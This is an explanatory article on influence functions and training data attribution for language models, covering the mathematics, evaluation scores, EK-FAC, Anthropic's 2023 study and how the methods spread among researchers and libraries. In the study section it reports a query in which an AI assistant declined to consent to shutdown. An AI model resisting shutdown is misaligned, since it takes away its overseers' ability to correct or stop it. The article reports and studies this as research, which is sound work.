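# Academic use of influence functions on language models since 2023

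## Influence functions and the 2023 study at Anthropic

Influence functions are a statistical method for estimating how a trained model would change if one of its training examples were given more or less weight, or removed. Frank Hampel introduced them in robust statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic and the University of Toronto applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest network previously studied this way had 300 million. Researchers at universities, nonprofits and other laboratories have since adapted and checked the approach.

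Training data attribution, or attribution for short, is the wider task of estimating how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model. The behaviour under study is called the query. For a language model, the query is usually a prompt with a particular completion, and the quantity to explain is the log-probability the model gives that completion. An attribution method gives each training example a score for each query.

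The most natural meaning for that score is the leave-one-out effect, which is how much the output changes when the model is retrained without the example. Measuring this for every document in a corpus of millions would take millions of training runs, and random variation between runs would probably hide most of the effects. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining, using gradients and a Hessian. The gradient of a quantity lists its slope with respect to each model parameter. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce), and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction around the model's parameters.

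### The influence formula

Training on examples $z_1, \dots, z_N$ looks for the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimise the average loss

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta).$$

Giving one example, $z_m$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$ changes the quantity to minimise to $J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z_m, \theta)$. The best parameters then depend on $\epsilon$, and this function, $\theta^\star(\epsilon)$, is called the response function. Setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes the example, and setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ adds a second copy.

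At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\theta^\star(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$ gives $H \, \frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star) = 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $J$. Hence

$$\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

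What matters in the end is some measured output $f$, such as the log-probability of the query's completion, and the chain rule supplies it:

$$I_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^\star)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

Multiplying by $\epsilon$ gives the predicted change in $f$. The formula has three factors. The training gradient is the push that $z_m$ exerts on the parameters, and the query gradient is the sensitivity of the output to changes in the parameters. The inverse Hessian rescales each direction, because a given push moves the parameters far where the loss is flat and only slightly where it curves sharply.

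For example, suppose a model with one parameter $\theta$ predicts the same value for each of the data points 1, 2 and 6. With squared-error loss $(z-\theta)^2$, the fitted value is the mean, 3. The Hessian is 2, and the gradient for the example 6 is $-2(6-3) = -6$, so $d\theta^\star/d\epsilon = 3$. Removing the 6 corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/3$, which gives a shift of $-1$ and an estimated fitted value of 2.0. Refitting on 1 and 2 gives 1.5.

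The estimated shift has the right direction but is a third too small. The true response function is the curve $\theta^\star(\epsilon) = (3+6\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$, and the formula follows its tangent at $\epsilon = 0$ all the way to $\epsilon = -1/3$. In other words, the Hessian still includes the curvature contributed by the removed 6. Without that curvature the Hessian is 4/3, and a step computed with that value gives exactly 1.5. Statisticians have long known a correction of this kind, the one-step Newton approximation, which divides by one minus the example's share of the curvature. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) built an attribution method on it. The correction hardly matters for one document among millions, but it does matter when somebody removes a large share of the data at once.

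Adding a query introduces a second source of error. Suppose the query is a new observation of 4, and $f$ is the squared error on it, which is 1 at $\theta = 3$. The query gradient is $-2$ and the influence of the 6 is $-(-2)\times\frac{1}{2}\times(-6) = -6$, so removing the 6 should raise the squared error by 2, to 3. After refitting, it is actually 6.25. The prediction is too low partly because the parameter moved further than predicted, and partly because the formula treats $f$ as a line when it is a curve.

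### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The derivation requires a unique minimum and training that reaches it, and neural networks meet neither condition. Many different parameter settings fit the training data about equally well, so the Hessian can be singular, with no inverse, and no single response function exists. Developers also stop training early, to save money and avoid overfitting, at a point where the loss may curve downwards in some directions. *Steering by Influence*, a paper from October 2026, states that the formula is undefined under these conditions.

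Practitioners change the influence formula in two ways. They replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian $G$, which treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and never has negative curvature. They also add a small constant $\lambda$, called damping, to the curvature in every direction so that the matrix can always be inverted. For some years it was unclear what the resulting estimates meant, because Basu and colleagues had found in 2020 that influence estimates for deep networks often failed to match the results of retraining, and had called them fragile.

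Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five causes:

- Retraining from scratch begins at random weights and can end in a different minimum, whereas the formula describes movement away from the finished weights.
- Damping holds the parameters close to where they were.
- If training stopped early, further training changes the network whether or not anyone deletes an example.
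- The formula replaces a curve with its tangent, as in the example with 1, 2 and 6.
- Software solves for the inverse only approximately.

They measured each of these on tasks ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer transformer. The starting point, the damping and the unfinished training accounted for most of the gap. The linear approximation and the solver added little when they removed only one example, but the error from the linear approximation rose sharply as they removed more.

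From this they concluded that influence functions answer a different question accurately. The object they approximate is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the solution of

$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(h(\theta, x_i),\, h(\theta^s, x_i)\big) + \epsilon L(z_m, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\theta^s$ stands for the weights at which training stopped, $h$ for the network's outputs on an input $x_i$, and $D_i$ for a Bregman divergence, a measure of distance between two sets of outputs derived from the loss. The first term penalises changes in the predictions on the training data, the second raises or lowers the weight of $z_m$, and the third keeps the parameters near $\theta^s$. The PBRF is thus the model obtained by starting at $\theta^s$ and adjusting for one example while changing everything else as little as possible.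 Because the first term is at its minimum at $\theta^s$, $\theta^s$ counts as an optimum of the new objective even when training was incomplete. Repeating the derivation above on this objective yields the patched formula, with $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$ in place of $H^{-1}$, and without further approximation for infinitesimal $\epsilon$.

Bae and colleagues supported this reading with a comparison on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The table gives the Pearson correlations between the influence estimates and the change in test loss for five networks, under three kinds of ground truth.

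| Network | Retraining from random weights | Retraining from finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Their experiments deleted 20 random examples, one at a time, so the individual figures in the retraining columns are noisy and the negative ones need no special explanation. The contrast with the last column is far too large for that. (Rank correlations with the PBRF are less uniform, and fall to 0.52 for LeNet.)

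Whether the PBRF is a good enough substitute for retraining depends on the use. Bae and colleagues argue that it works as well as retraining for finding influential or mislabelled examples, and in one respect better, because it excludes the unwanted effect of simply training for longer. But what a model would have done if a document had never been in the corpus depends on training from the start. A document could have helped to trigger an early reorganisation of the network on which all later learning built, and still have almost no influence at the final weights. Unrolling methods, which differentiate through the training run itself, are one response to this problem.

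### The linear datamodeling score

The PBRF tests whether an estimate describes the local response correctly. To test predictions about actual retraining, most researchers use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues defined in 2023. The procedure sidesteps single deletions, whose effects are tiny, and works with large random subsets. Draw subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$, each containing a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the training data. Train a new model on each one and record its output $f$ on the query $z$. Separately, predict each output by adding up the attribution scores $\tau_i(z)$ of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ (Spearman's) between the two lists,

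$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau, z) = \rho\left(\big\{f(z;\theta^\star(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\; \Big\{\sum_{i \in S_j}\tau_i(z)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\right),$$

averaged over many queries. A score of 1 means that the method puts the retrained models in the right order, and 0 that its ordering carries no information.

The LDS compares only the order of the predicted and true values. In the example with 1, 2 and 6, the three subsets of two numbers have true means of 1.5, 3.5 and 4, and the formula gives 2, 3.33 and 3.67. All three predictions are wrong, but they rank the subsets correctly, so the LDS is 1.

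Measured LDS values are usually too low, because two models trained on the same subset with different random seeds give different outputs. The current definition therefore compares predictions with the expected output over seeds, which researchers approximate by averaging several runs per subset. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) work out the size of the bias in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. With $R$ runs per subset, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + r/R}$, where $r$ is the variance due to random seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. The rank correlation behaves similarly. They estimate $r$ at 3.43 for a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset and 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 on WikiText-2. At five runs per subset, the measured score is therefore nearly a quarter below the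 true score for the image classifier and about 4% below it for GPT-2. The 2024 paper that introduced the attribution method SOURCE, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, had already reported that the scores of several methods rose with more runs, and its experiments were run as many times as the budget allowed. LDS values from different studies are thus hard to compare unless the studies used similar numbers of runs.

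Adding up scores also assumes that examples contribute independently. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) includes a nonlinear predictor whose direct forecasts correlate at 0.738 with the retrained outputs, but its LDS is only 0.386 because LDS measures only the additive part. This limitation hardly affects influence functions, which are already additive. The number of training runs is a bigger obstacle. A hundred subsets with five runs each require 500 runs, which is feasible for a small network but not for a model with 52 billion parameters.

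### How EK-FAC makes the inverse affordable

The formula requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that matrix has roughly $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. The usual workaround before 2023 was LiSSA, an iterative algorithm that never builds the matrix but must be rerun for every query. Each run often takes thousands of steps, and each step requires at least as much computation as a gradient. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) instead builds a compact approximation of the matrix once and reuses it. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) introduced the method to speed up training, and Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply it to influence functions.

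1. Treat each layer separately and ignore any curvature that links weights in different layers.
2. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights on one input is the product of two vectors: the signals entering the layer and the gradient at its output. Estimate one matrix of average products for the signals ($A$) and one for the output gradients ($S$). If signals and gradients were independent, the layer's curvature would be exactly the Kronecker product of the two, a large matrix made of copies of $S$ scaled by the entries of $A$.
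3. Compute the eigenvectors of $A$ and of $S$. Combined, they give a set of directions along which the approximate curvature separates into single numbers.
4. Measure how much the real gradients vary along each of these directions, and use the measured values in place of the ones that the independence assumption implies. This is the eigenvalue correction.
5. To multiply a vector by the inverse, rotate it into these directions, divide each coordinate by its measured curvature plus the damping, and rotate back.

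A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the full matrix would hold a trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ hold only a million each. Text complicates the method because a layer processes many tokens (word fragments) per sequence, and their gradients are not independent. Grosse and colleagues fitted $A$ and $S$ as though they were independent, then used gradients summed over the whole sequence in step 4, which only partly corrects the error.

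### The study of 2023

Grosse and colleagues wanted to know how a language model produces outputs such as the solution to a problem or a request not to be switched off. The model might be splicing together memorized passages or drawing on something more general, and the training sequences that most influenced the output should help distinguish these possibilities. The study used four Anthropic research models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters.

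The researchers first checked the calculation against the PBRF. They compared the scores of 500 training examples with the result of optimising the proximal objective directly, both on small public datasets and, with five queries, on the 810-million-parameter model. EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, in a fraction of the computing time. Both did clearly better than a plain product of the two gradients, which leaves out curvature. They did not run this check on larger models, and even at 810 million parameters the ground truth was an approximation, reached by many optimisation steps. They did not retrain a language model of any size without the highest-scoring sequences.

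Once the inverse took little compute, the training gradients became the bottleneck. Calculating a gradient for every sequence in the corpus takes as much compute as pretraining. The researchers first tried TF-IDF filtering, a standard information retrieval technique that scores documents by the rare words they share with a query. They kept the 10,000 best matches and computed influence only for those. But the filter favours shared wording, so it misses cases where a model generalises from a text related to the query only in theme. In his talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse called the approach unworkable for that reason.

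The alternative, query batching, computes each training gradient once, compares it with many queries and then discards it. This works because a training gradient does not depend on the query. The processed query gradients must all fit in memory, so the team compressed each of their matrices to rank 32, with almost no loss of accuracy. The team ran queries in batches of about 50 and scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens (about five billion tokens). It had estimated that scanning about half as many would usually find enough sequences as influential as the best ones found by TF-IDF.

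#### Findings

Influence was sparse but not concentrated in a few documents. For most queries, the upper tail of the scores roughly followed a power law. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of scanned sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues call this measure crude because it discards the negative scores. Individual sequences had small effects. An influence of 1 means that one extra copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the completion by about 2.7, and no sequence was that influential for any of the eight queries in this analysis. The team found no clear copying in ordinary answers, although the top results for famous quotations contained the quoted passage.

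The patterns of influence were more abstract in larger models. One query came from a conversation in which an AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short strings with the query, such as "continue existing", but were barely related to it in meaning. For the largest model, the top sequence was a piece of science fiction in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. For a word problem about selling clips, the influential sequences included a legal text about clips in a lift shaft for the small model and worked arithmetic for the large one. Grosse and colleagues take the role-playing examples as evidence for imitation and as weak evidence against planning, since they saw no influential texts about complex plans. They add that if a model learned to plan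 from very many examples, no single example might rank among the most influential.

These comparisons rest on the team's reading of selected sequences. The team excluded sequences whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens, without knowing whether those reflected an error of the method or a real effect. A few of the printed examples ranked second, third or fourth rather than first. However, crowdworkers who summarised the top sequences for seven queries judged most of them relevant.

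The cross-lingual result is easier to check because it consists of measured scores. The team took the ten most influential English sequences for two queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and recomputed the influence of the same sequences on the translations. This influence was close to zero in the smallest model and grew with model size. Grosse said in the talk that at 52 billion parameters it was as strong across languages as within English.

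Influence was surprisingly sensitive to word order. Sequences influenced a query such as "The first President of the United States was", completed by "George Washington", only if the office came before the name. To rule out a quirk of the corpus, the team wrote artificial sentences about Zorald Pfaff, the first president of an invented republic. Rewordings that kept the order remained influential. Putting the name first reduced the influence to about what the name had by itself, so the model had apparently learned nothing from the stated relation. Order also mattered for translations, where English followed by Mandarin influenced an English-to-Mandarin query much more than the same text in the opposite order.

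#### Limits that the study states

Grosse and colleagues list the study's limitations early in the paper. They validated their influence estimates against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) and left open how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena people care about. The Gauss–Newton Hessian treats the network as linear in its parameters, so the method cannot capture learning that requires several weight matrices to change together. They computed influence only for the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights, and held the attention layers fixed. They searched only a fraction of the corpus, so they probably missed sequences more influential than those they show.

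The four models were only pretrained, while many of the queries came from a larger assistant that had also been fine-tuned. The results therefore help explain how a pretrained model became able to give a response, but reveal little about why the fine-tuned assistant chose it. The influence patterns also changed so much between 810 million and 52 billion parameters that the team was unsure how far they would carry over to the assistant.

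### What outsiders could not repeat

Nobody outside Anthropic could recompute these scores, because the four models were internal research models, distinct from the commercial Claude, and the sequences came from the company's own pretraining data. Anthropic's web page for the study offers an abstract and the paper. An outsider could read the printed sequences but could not search the rest of the corpus for higher-scoring ones, measure how common a theme such as machines resisting shutdown was in it, or retrain a model without the top results to see whether the behaviour changed. Anyone could implement the method, since the paper gives the equations in full, and the open-source library Kronfluence later provided working code.

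Word order was the exception, because researchers can test it without the models or the data. Owain Evans and others fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts stated in one order and tested it on the reverse order. As Grosse reported in the same talk, the probabilities for the reversed facts were essentially at chance, an effect now known as the reversal curse. This is evidence from actual training for a pattern that influence functions had suggested first, although it comes from fine-tuning a different model.

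The rest had to wait for work on fully open models, which are released with their weights, training data and training code. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that these are much rarer than models with closed weights or only downloadable weights. The most widely used of these in 2023 was the Pythia family, 16 models of various sizes released that year. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI followed.

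## Which researchers carried the methods between institutions

Academics had done much of the work behind the 2023 study before anyone used it at Anthropic. In a December 2023 talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse called himself a visiting researcher at the company. He introduced Juhan Bae and Cem Anil as students of his who had also been working there, and said that the project relied heavily on Bae's doctoral research. Nelson Elhage had built the core infrastructure. The paper lists all 17 authors under Anthropic. It also lists Grosse, Bae and Anil, the three core research contributors, under the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto.

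Grosse's work on the underlying mathematics goes back to at least 2015, when he and James Martens published K-FAC, the curvature approximation that EK-FAC refines. His University of Toronto publications page then lists papers that use K-FAC or related methods for convolutional networks, distributed training, reinforcement learning and pruning. The first one listed on influence functions is the 2022 PBRF paper. Bae's GitHub profile shows code for "noisy" versions of K-FAC and EK-FAC, as well as torch-influence, a small library hosted under the account of Alston Lo, who co-wrote the PBRF paper.

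Some of the expertise came from outside Toronto. A different group had published EK-FAC in 2018, so Toronto's researchers could have learned it from the paper. Anthropic's Esin Durmus had worked with Faisal Ladhak and Tatsunori Hashimoto on tracing the errors of fine-tuned language models to training examples. Anthropic also supplied the large models and their corpus.

### Following the shared authors

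Bae and Grosse continued to work together, publishing *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* in 2024 with Wu Lin of the Vector Institute and Jonathan Lorraine, who listed the chipmaker NVIDIA as an affiliation alongside Toronto and Vector. Its method, SOURCE, uses a few saved checkpoints to approximate differentiation through the training run. Grosse had presented this approach at Stanford in April 2024, a month before the paper appeared, in *Challenges in Scalable Training Data Attribution*. The authors credit Ontario, the Canadian government and the Vector Institute's sponsors with part of the resources, and the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures with Bae's funding. They mention no support from Anthropic, although Grosse lists it as one of his affiliations.

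Also in May 2024, *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoGra, which compresses gradients so that they take less memory and can be stored for reuse. Ten of the 14 authors, including the lead author, Sang Keun Choe, belonged to Carnegie Mellon University. Bae and Grosse were the two Toronto authors, and a footnote names Bae as one of three main contributors besides Choe. This is the best evidence of a member of the 2023 team doing substantial work in another institution's project, though the paper does not specify what Bae did. One component of LoGra, a way of choosing which gradient directions to keep, uses K-FAC, which would fit Toronto's expertise. But the K-FAC paper had been public for nine years, and Choe and colleagues credit the general idea of projecting gradients to earlier methods from elsewhere, including TRAK.

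Researchers at Carnegie Mellon also had related experience. Choe's website describes earlier work on meta-learning and on Betty, a software library for nested optimisation problems, which often require the same kind of inverse-Hessian calculation as influence functions.

The open-source library Kronfluence connects many of the same people. Its GitHub README names Bae, Omkar Dige and Adil Asif as the main contributors, and points users to the 2023 paper for the method. It also thanks seven people for feedback during development, including Lev McKinney and Laura Ruis. The other five (Choe, Hwijeen Ahn, Minsoo Kang, Youngseog Chung and Kewen Zhao) are among the LoGra paper's authors. They probably tried the library while preparing their comparison with EK-FAC, which they called the only baseline they could run at that scale, but the README does not state this.

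Choe and McKinney also commented on the SOURCE manuscript. McKinney had been a research engineer at the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, and his profile there, *Lev McKinney*, now lists him at the University of Toronto. The profile includes a February 2026 paper on Concept Influence, which attributes a model's behaviour to directions in its internal representations instead of to individual test examples. Ruis was later first author, and Bae third, of a paper tracing language models' reasoning to their pretraining data, according to dblp's *Juhan Bae* page.

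Bae and colleagues also thanked Andrew Wang in the SOURCE paper, and he led the next Toronto paper, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). It starts from the EK-FAC estimate and improves it with a few hundred further iterations, both for ordinary influence functions and for SOURCE. The second author, Elisa Nguyen of the University of Tübingen, had already published on attribution with Minjoon Seo and Seong Joon Oh, who do not appear on the Toronto papers. The SOURCE paper cited their findings on random variation between training runs more than a year before the joint work with Nguyen appeared.

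Researchers with ties to Cambridge worked with both Toronto authors, first Bae and then Grosse. Bruno Mlodozeniec, David Krueger, Richard Turner and others published a paper with Bae in 2025 on influence functions for diffusion models, which generate images. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner then joined Grosse on *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, presented at the NeurIPS conference later that year. In June 2025, Bae, Zachary Coalson, Nicholas Carlini and Sanghyun Hong published IF-Guide, which uses influence scores to make language models less toxic. The online bibliography *Juhan Bae* lists two more 2025 papers, one on who uses attribution and for what, and one on attribution with limited access to the model.

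### Where they work in late 2026

According to his University of Toronto page, Grosse is both an associate professor there and a member of technical staff on Anthropic's Alignment Science team, where he works on training data attribution. He also mentors for MATS, a fellowship programme for people entering AI alignment research. On MATS's *Roger Grosse* page, he offers fellows projects on improving influence functions or on using attribution to study alignment problems such as emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more broadly. Mentoring usually involves one to two hours of individual meetings a week, so it is a direct way to pass know-how to newcomers. The page does not list what earlier fellows produced.

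Anil completed a doctorate at Toronto under Grosse and Geoffrey Hinton and is now a research scientist on the same Anthropic team, according to his University of Toronto page. The papers he lists there include work on jailbreaking, deceptive models and sabotage, but only the 2023 paper is about attribution. Nothing in the list suggests that he helped other institutions adopt the method.

Bae appears on far more of the later papers, but his current affiliation is harder to determine. He submitted his thesis, *Beyond Gradients: Using Curvature Information for Deep Learning*, at Toronto in 2025. His GitHub profile gives his location as Seoul and lists no employer. Choe's website still describes him as a final-year doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, but it lists no publication after 2023 and is probably out of date.

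### Groups with their own roots

Attribution research at MIT began before the 2023 Anthropic study and has continued separately. In 2022, Andrew Ilyas, Sung Min Park, Logan Engstrom, Guillaume Leclerc and Aleksander Madry published *Datamodels*, on predicting a model's outputs from which examples it was trained on. Four of them, with Kristian Georgiev in place of Engstrom, published TRAK in March 2023, five months before the Anthropic study. In 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom published MAGIC, which computes the influence function exactly by backpropagating through the whole training run. None of these three papers shares an author with the Anthropic study.

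Researchers at Toronto also adopted an evaluation method from MIT, apparently just by reading about it. The LDS, which comes from the TRAK paper, is the main test in both the SOURCE paper and the work of Wang and colleagues. Neither paper has an author in common with TRAK or mentions one in its acknowledgements.

Google researchers were tracing predictions to training examples by 2020, when Garima Pruthi, Frederick Liu, Satyen Kale and Mukund Sundararajan published a method that compares gradients at several points in training. Liu also co-wrote a 2022 paper on tracing a language model's factual knowledge to its training data. Another Google group set the size record that stood until Anthropic's study, with networks of 300 million parameters. Google researchers later designed TrackStar for whole pretraining corpora.

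Stanford's involvement is even older, since Koh and Liang wrote their 2017 paper there. James Zou of Stanford took a different approach, data valuation, which divides the credit for a model's performance among its training examples. He published *Data Shapley* with Amirata Ghorbani in 2019 and *Beta Shapley* with Yongchan Kwon in 2022. In October 2023, Kwon and Zou, with Eric Wu and Kevin Wu, introduced DataInf, an influence method for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. This was two months after Anthropic's study and half a year before Grosse's Stanford talk. Two months is very little time for a new project, so they had probably begun before the study came out. The first documented link between Kwon and the Toronto circle comes later, in the LoGra paper, where Choe and colleagues thank him for feedback on an early draft.

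The software library dattri came from the University of Illinois in 2024. None of its ten authors, who include Junwei Deng and Jiaqi Ma, worked on the 2023 study. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, developed the library Bergson with people from the MATS fellowship. Grosse is also part of MATS, but the programme has many mentors, so this doesn't show that he worked with the Bergson developers.

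Timaeus, a research organisation led by Jesse Hoogland, came to influence functions from the study of loss landscapes. ML Anthology's *Hoogland, Jesse* page lists two 2025 papers on how the geometry of the loss changes while a transformer learns. One concerns degeneracy, the existence of directions in which the parameters can move with almost no effect on the loss. Such directions also make the Hessian singular. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, by Kreer, Wu and colleagues, avoids inverting the Hessian by averaging over many parameter settings near the trained one. It cites the 2023 study among several earlier works, including statistics papers from the 1970s and 1980s. The documents show no connection to Anthropic beyond this citation. Hoogland's group published this work at ICLR 2026, along with a second attribution paper on how influence changes over the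 stages of training.

### Teaching material

The methods are also taught. Bau Lab's *Importance of training data points* explains the 2022 analysis of the PBRF and then the Anthropic study.

On the forum LessWrong, the explainer *If influence functions are not approximating leave one out* thanks Grosse for help in understanding his intuitions and hopes for the method, and adds that he does not agree with everything in the post. Another explainer there, *Influence functions why what and how*, relies instead on the published paper. A commenter on that second post defends the local approximation by pointing to Anthropic's results.

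Explainers and course pages are evidence that people found the ideas worth learning, but they are weak evidence of use, because a reader can understand influence functions without ever computing one. Grosse wrote lecture notes on second-order optimisation for a Toronto course in 2021, and the SOURCE paper cites them. The mathematical background to EK-FAC was therefore already available two years before Anthropic published its study.

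### Did people or publications spread the method?

On one account, the methods spread through people who moved between institutions. Grosse, Bae and Anil brought Toronto's methods to Anthropic, and Bae and Grosse then worked on them with researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Tübingen, Cambridge and elsewhere. Bae or Grosse co-wrote every later paper described above under shared authors, except McKinney's.

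This apparent support is partly a product of where one looks, since a bibliography of Bae's work contains only papers by Bae. A fairer test would start from all papers that use EK-FAC for attribution and count how many have no personal link to the 2023 team. The roles people played are more informative than the number of shared papers. Bae was a main contributor to LoGra and Kronfluence, and five people from the LoGra project gave feedback on Kronfluence. Andrew Wang commented on SOURCE and then extended it. These roles suggest sustained contact, through which researchers can pass on practical knowledge that a paper leaves out.

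According to the other account, papers and code would have spread the method anyway. The LDS reached Toronto without any visible personal link, and EK-FAC may well have done so too. Groups outside the Toronto circle also took up the question of whether influence functions work on large models. Wang and colleagues cite two such papers from September 2024, one by Yegor Klochkov and Yang Liu on inverse-Hessian calculations and one by Zhe Li and others entitled *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. Kronfluence has a permissive licence, and at least one other GitHub user has made a copy of the repository. (A copy does not mean that its owner ran the code.)

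The movement of people and the release of public code overlap as explanations for the spread of EK-FAC, because the code was largely the work of Bae, who had moved between institutions. He worked on the study at Anthropic and then helped write a library that anyone could install. Without him, somebody could have built one from the published equations, but it would probably have taken longer. Attribution for language models as a whole depended much less on this team, since researchers at MIT, Google and Stanford had their own methods and reasons to continue. The movement of people therefore explains the early spread of EK-FAC fairly well, but it explains little about TRAK, DataInf or the Bayesian approach.

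Stated affiliations are a poor guide to who did the work where. The table gives them as they appear on four papers.

| Paper | Grosse | Bae | Other institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, August 2023 | Anthropic, Toronto, Vector | Anthropic, Toronto, Vector | None |
| *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, May 2024 | Toronto, Vector, Anthropic | Toronto, Vector | NVIDIA |
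| Choe and colleagues, May 2024 | Toronto | Toronto | Carnegie Mellon, Georgia Tech, University of Southern California, MBZUAI |
| Wang and colleagues, July 2025 | Toronto, Vector, Schwartz Reisman Institute | Toronto, Vector | Tübingen |

Grosse listed Anthropic as an affiliation on one paper in May 2024 but not on another that month. He is very unlikely to have left and rejoined the company in between. More likely, authors list the institution under which they did the project, or follow the habits of whoever prepares the manuscript. That the 2025 paper doesn't list Anthropic is therefore no evidence that Grosse had stopped working there.

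Author lists are similarly limited because they show who contributed to the same paper but seldom who taught whom, and they can change between versions. Grosse's publication page lists 13 authors for the LoGra paper as presented at NeurIPS in 2025, without Minsoo Kang, who was listed on the 2024 version.

Acknowledgements can reveal contacts that author lists miss, but they also don't show whether a contact led to later work. Grosse and colleagues thank Koh and Liang for feedback on the 2023 manuscript, so both probably read it before it came out. They also thank Owain Evans, who soon afterwards ran the reversal-curse experiment with others. Evans had presumably seen the manuscript's word-order result by then, but he could have had the idea for the experiment earlier or got it from somewhere else. In 2024 Evans, Anil and Grosse co-wrote *Connecting the Dots* with others, on how language models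 piece together facts scattered through their training data. This shows that the three had worked together by then, but not where the idea for the earlier experiment came from.

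## Open-source libraries for computing influence

Since 2024, researchers have been able to compute influence scores for language models without writing the code themselves. The main open-source libraries are Kronfluence, LogIX, dattri, Bergson and dattri-LLM. They share many methods but differ more in how they handle the size of the gradients, which largely determines the models and datasets a user can study.

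### One gradient per example

Attribution needs a separate gradient for every training example, whereas ordinary training needs only the combined gradient of each batch, which the software discards after updating the weights. Each example's gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Choe and colleagues put its size at 16 gigabytes, using two bytes per number. A billion tokens, cut into sequences of 512, make nearly two million examples, and their gradients would take up about 31 petabytes.

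### Factored and full gradients

Most of a transformer's weights are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a weight matrix $W$. For a sequence of $T$ tokens, let $a_t$ be the layer's input at token $t$, and let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the layer's output at that token. The gradient for the weights is

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\, a_t^\top .$$

A program can carry out the sum and keep the resulting matrix, which is the full form. Or it can keep the vectors $a_t$ and $g_t$, the factored form, and carry out the sum only if it needs to. Both are exact. For a layer with $N_i$ inputs and $N_o$ outputs, the full form takes $N_i N_o$ numbers and the factored form takes $T(N_i + N_o)$. As Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, point out, the factored form is therefore smaller whenever

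$$T < \frac{N_i N_o}{N_i + N_o}.$$

With 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and 512 tokens, the factors contain about 4.2 million numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. At 2,048 tokens, the factors are as large as the full matrix and no longer save space.

The factors are also enough for comparing two examples $i$ and $j$, because the product of their gradients is

$$\big\langle \nabla_W L^{(i)}, \nabla_W L^{(j)} \big\rangle = \sum_{t}\sum_{s} \big(a_t^{(i)} \cdot a_s^{(j)}\big)\big(g_t^{(i)} \cdot g_s^{(j)}\big).$$

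This pairs every token of one sequence with every token of the other, so the number of multiplications grows with the square of the sequence length. In the layer above, one comparison takes roughly 2.1 billion multiplications. Building a full gradient takes about 8.6 billion, but each comparison after that takes only 17 million. For a single pair of examples, the factored form needs about an eighth as many multiplications as the full form. The two forms need about the same number to compare eight examples with eight others, and the full form needs fewer for larger batches.

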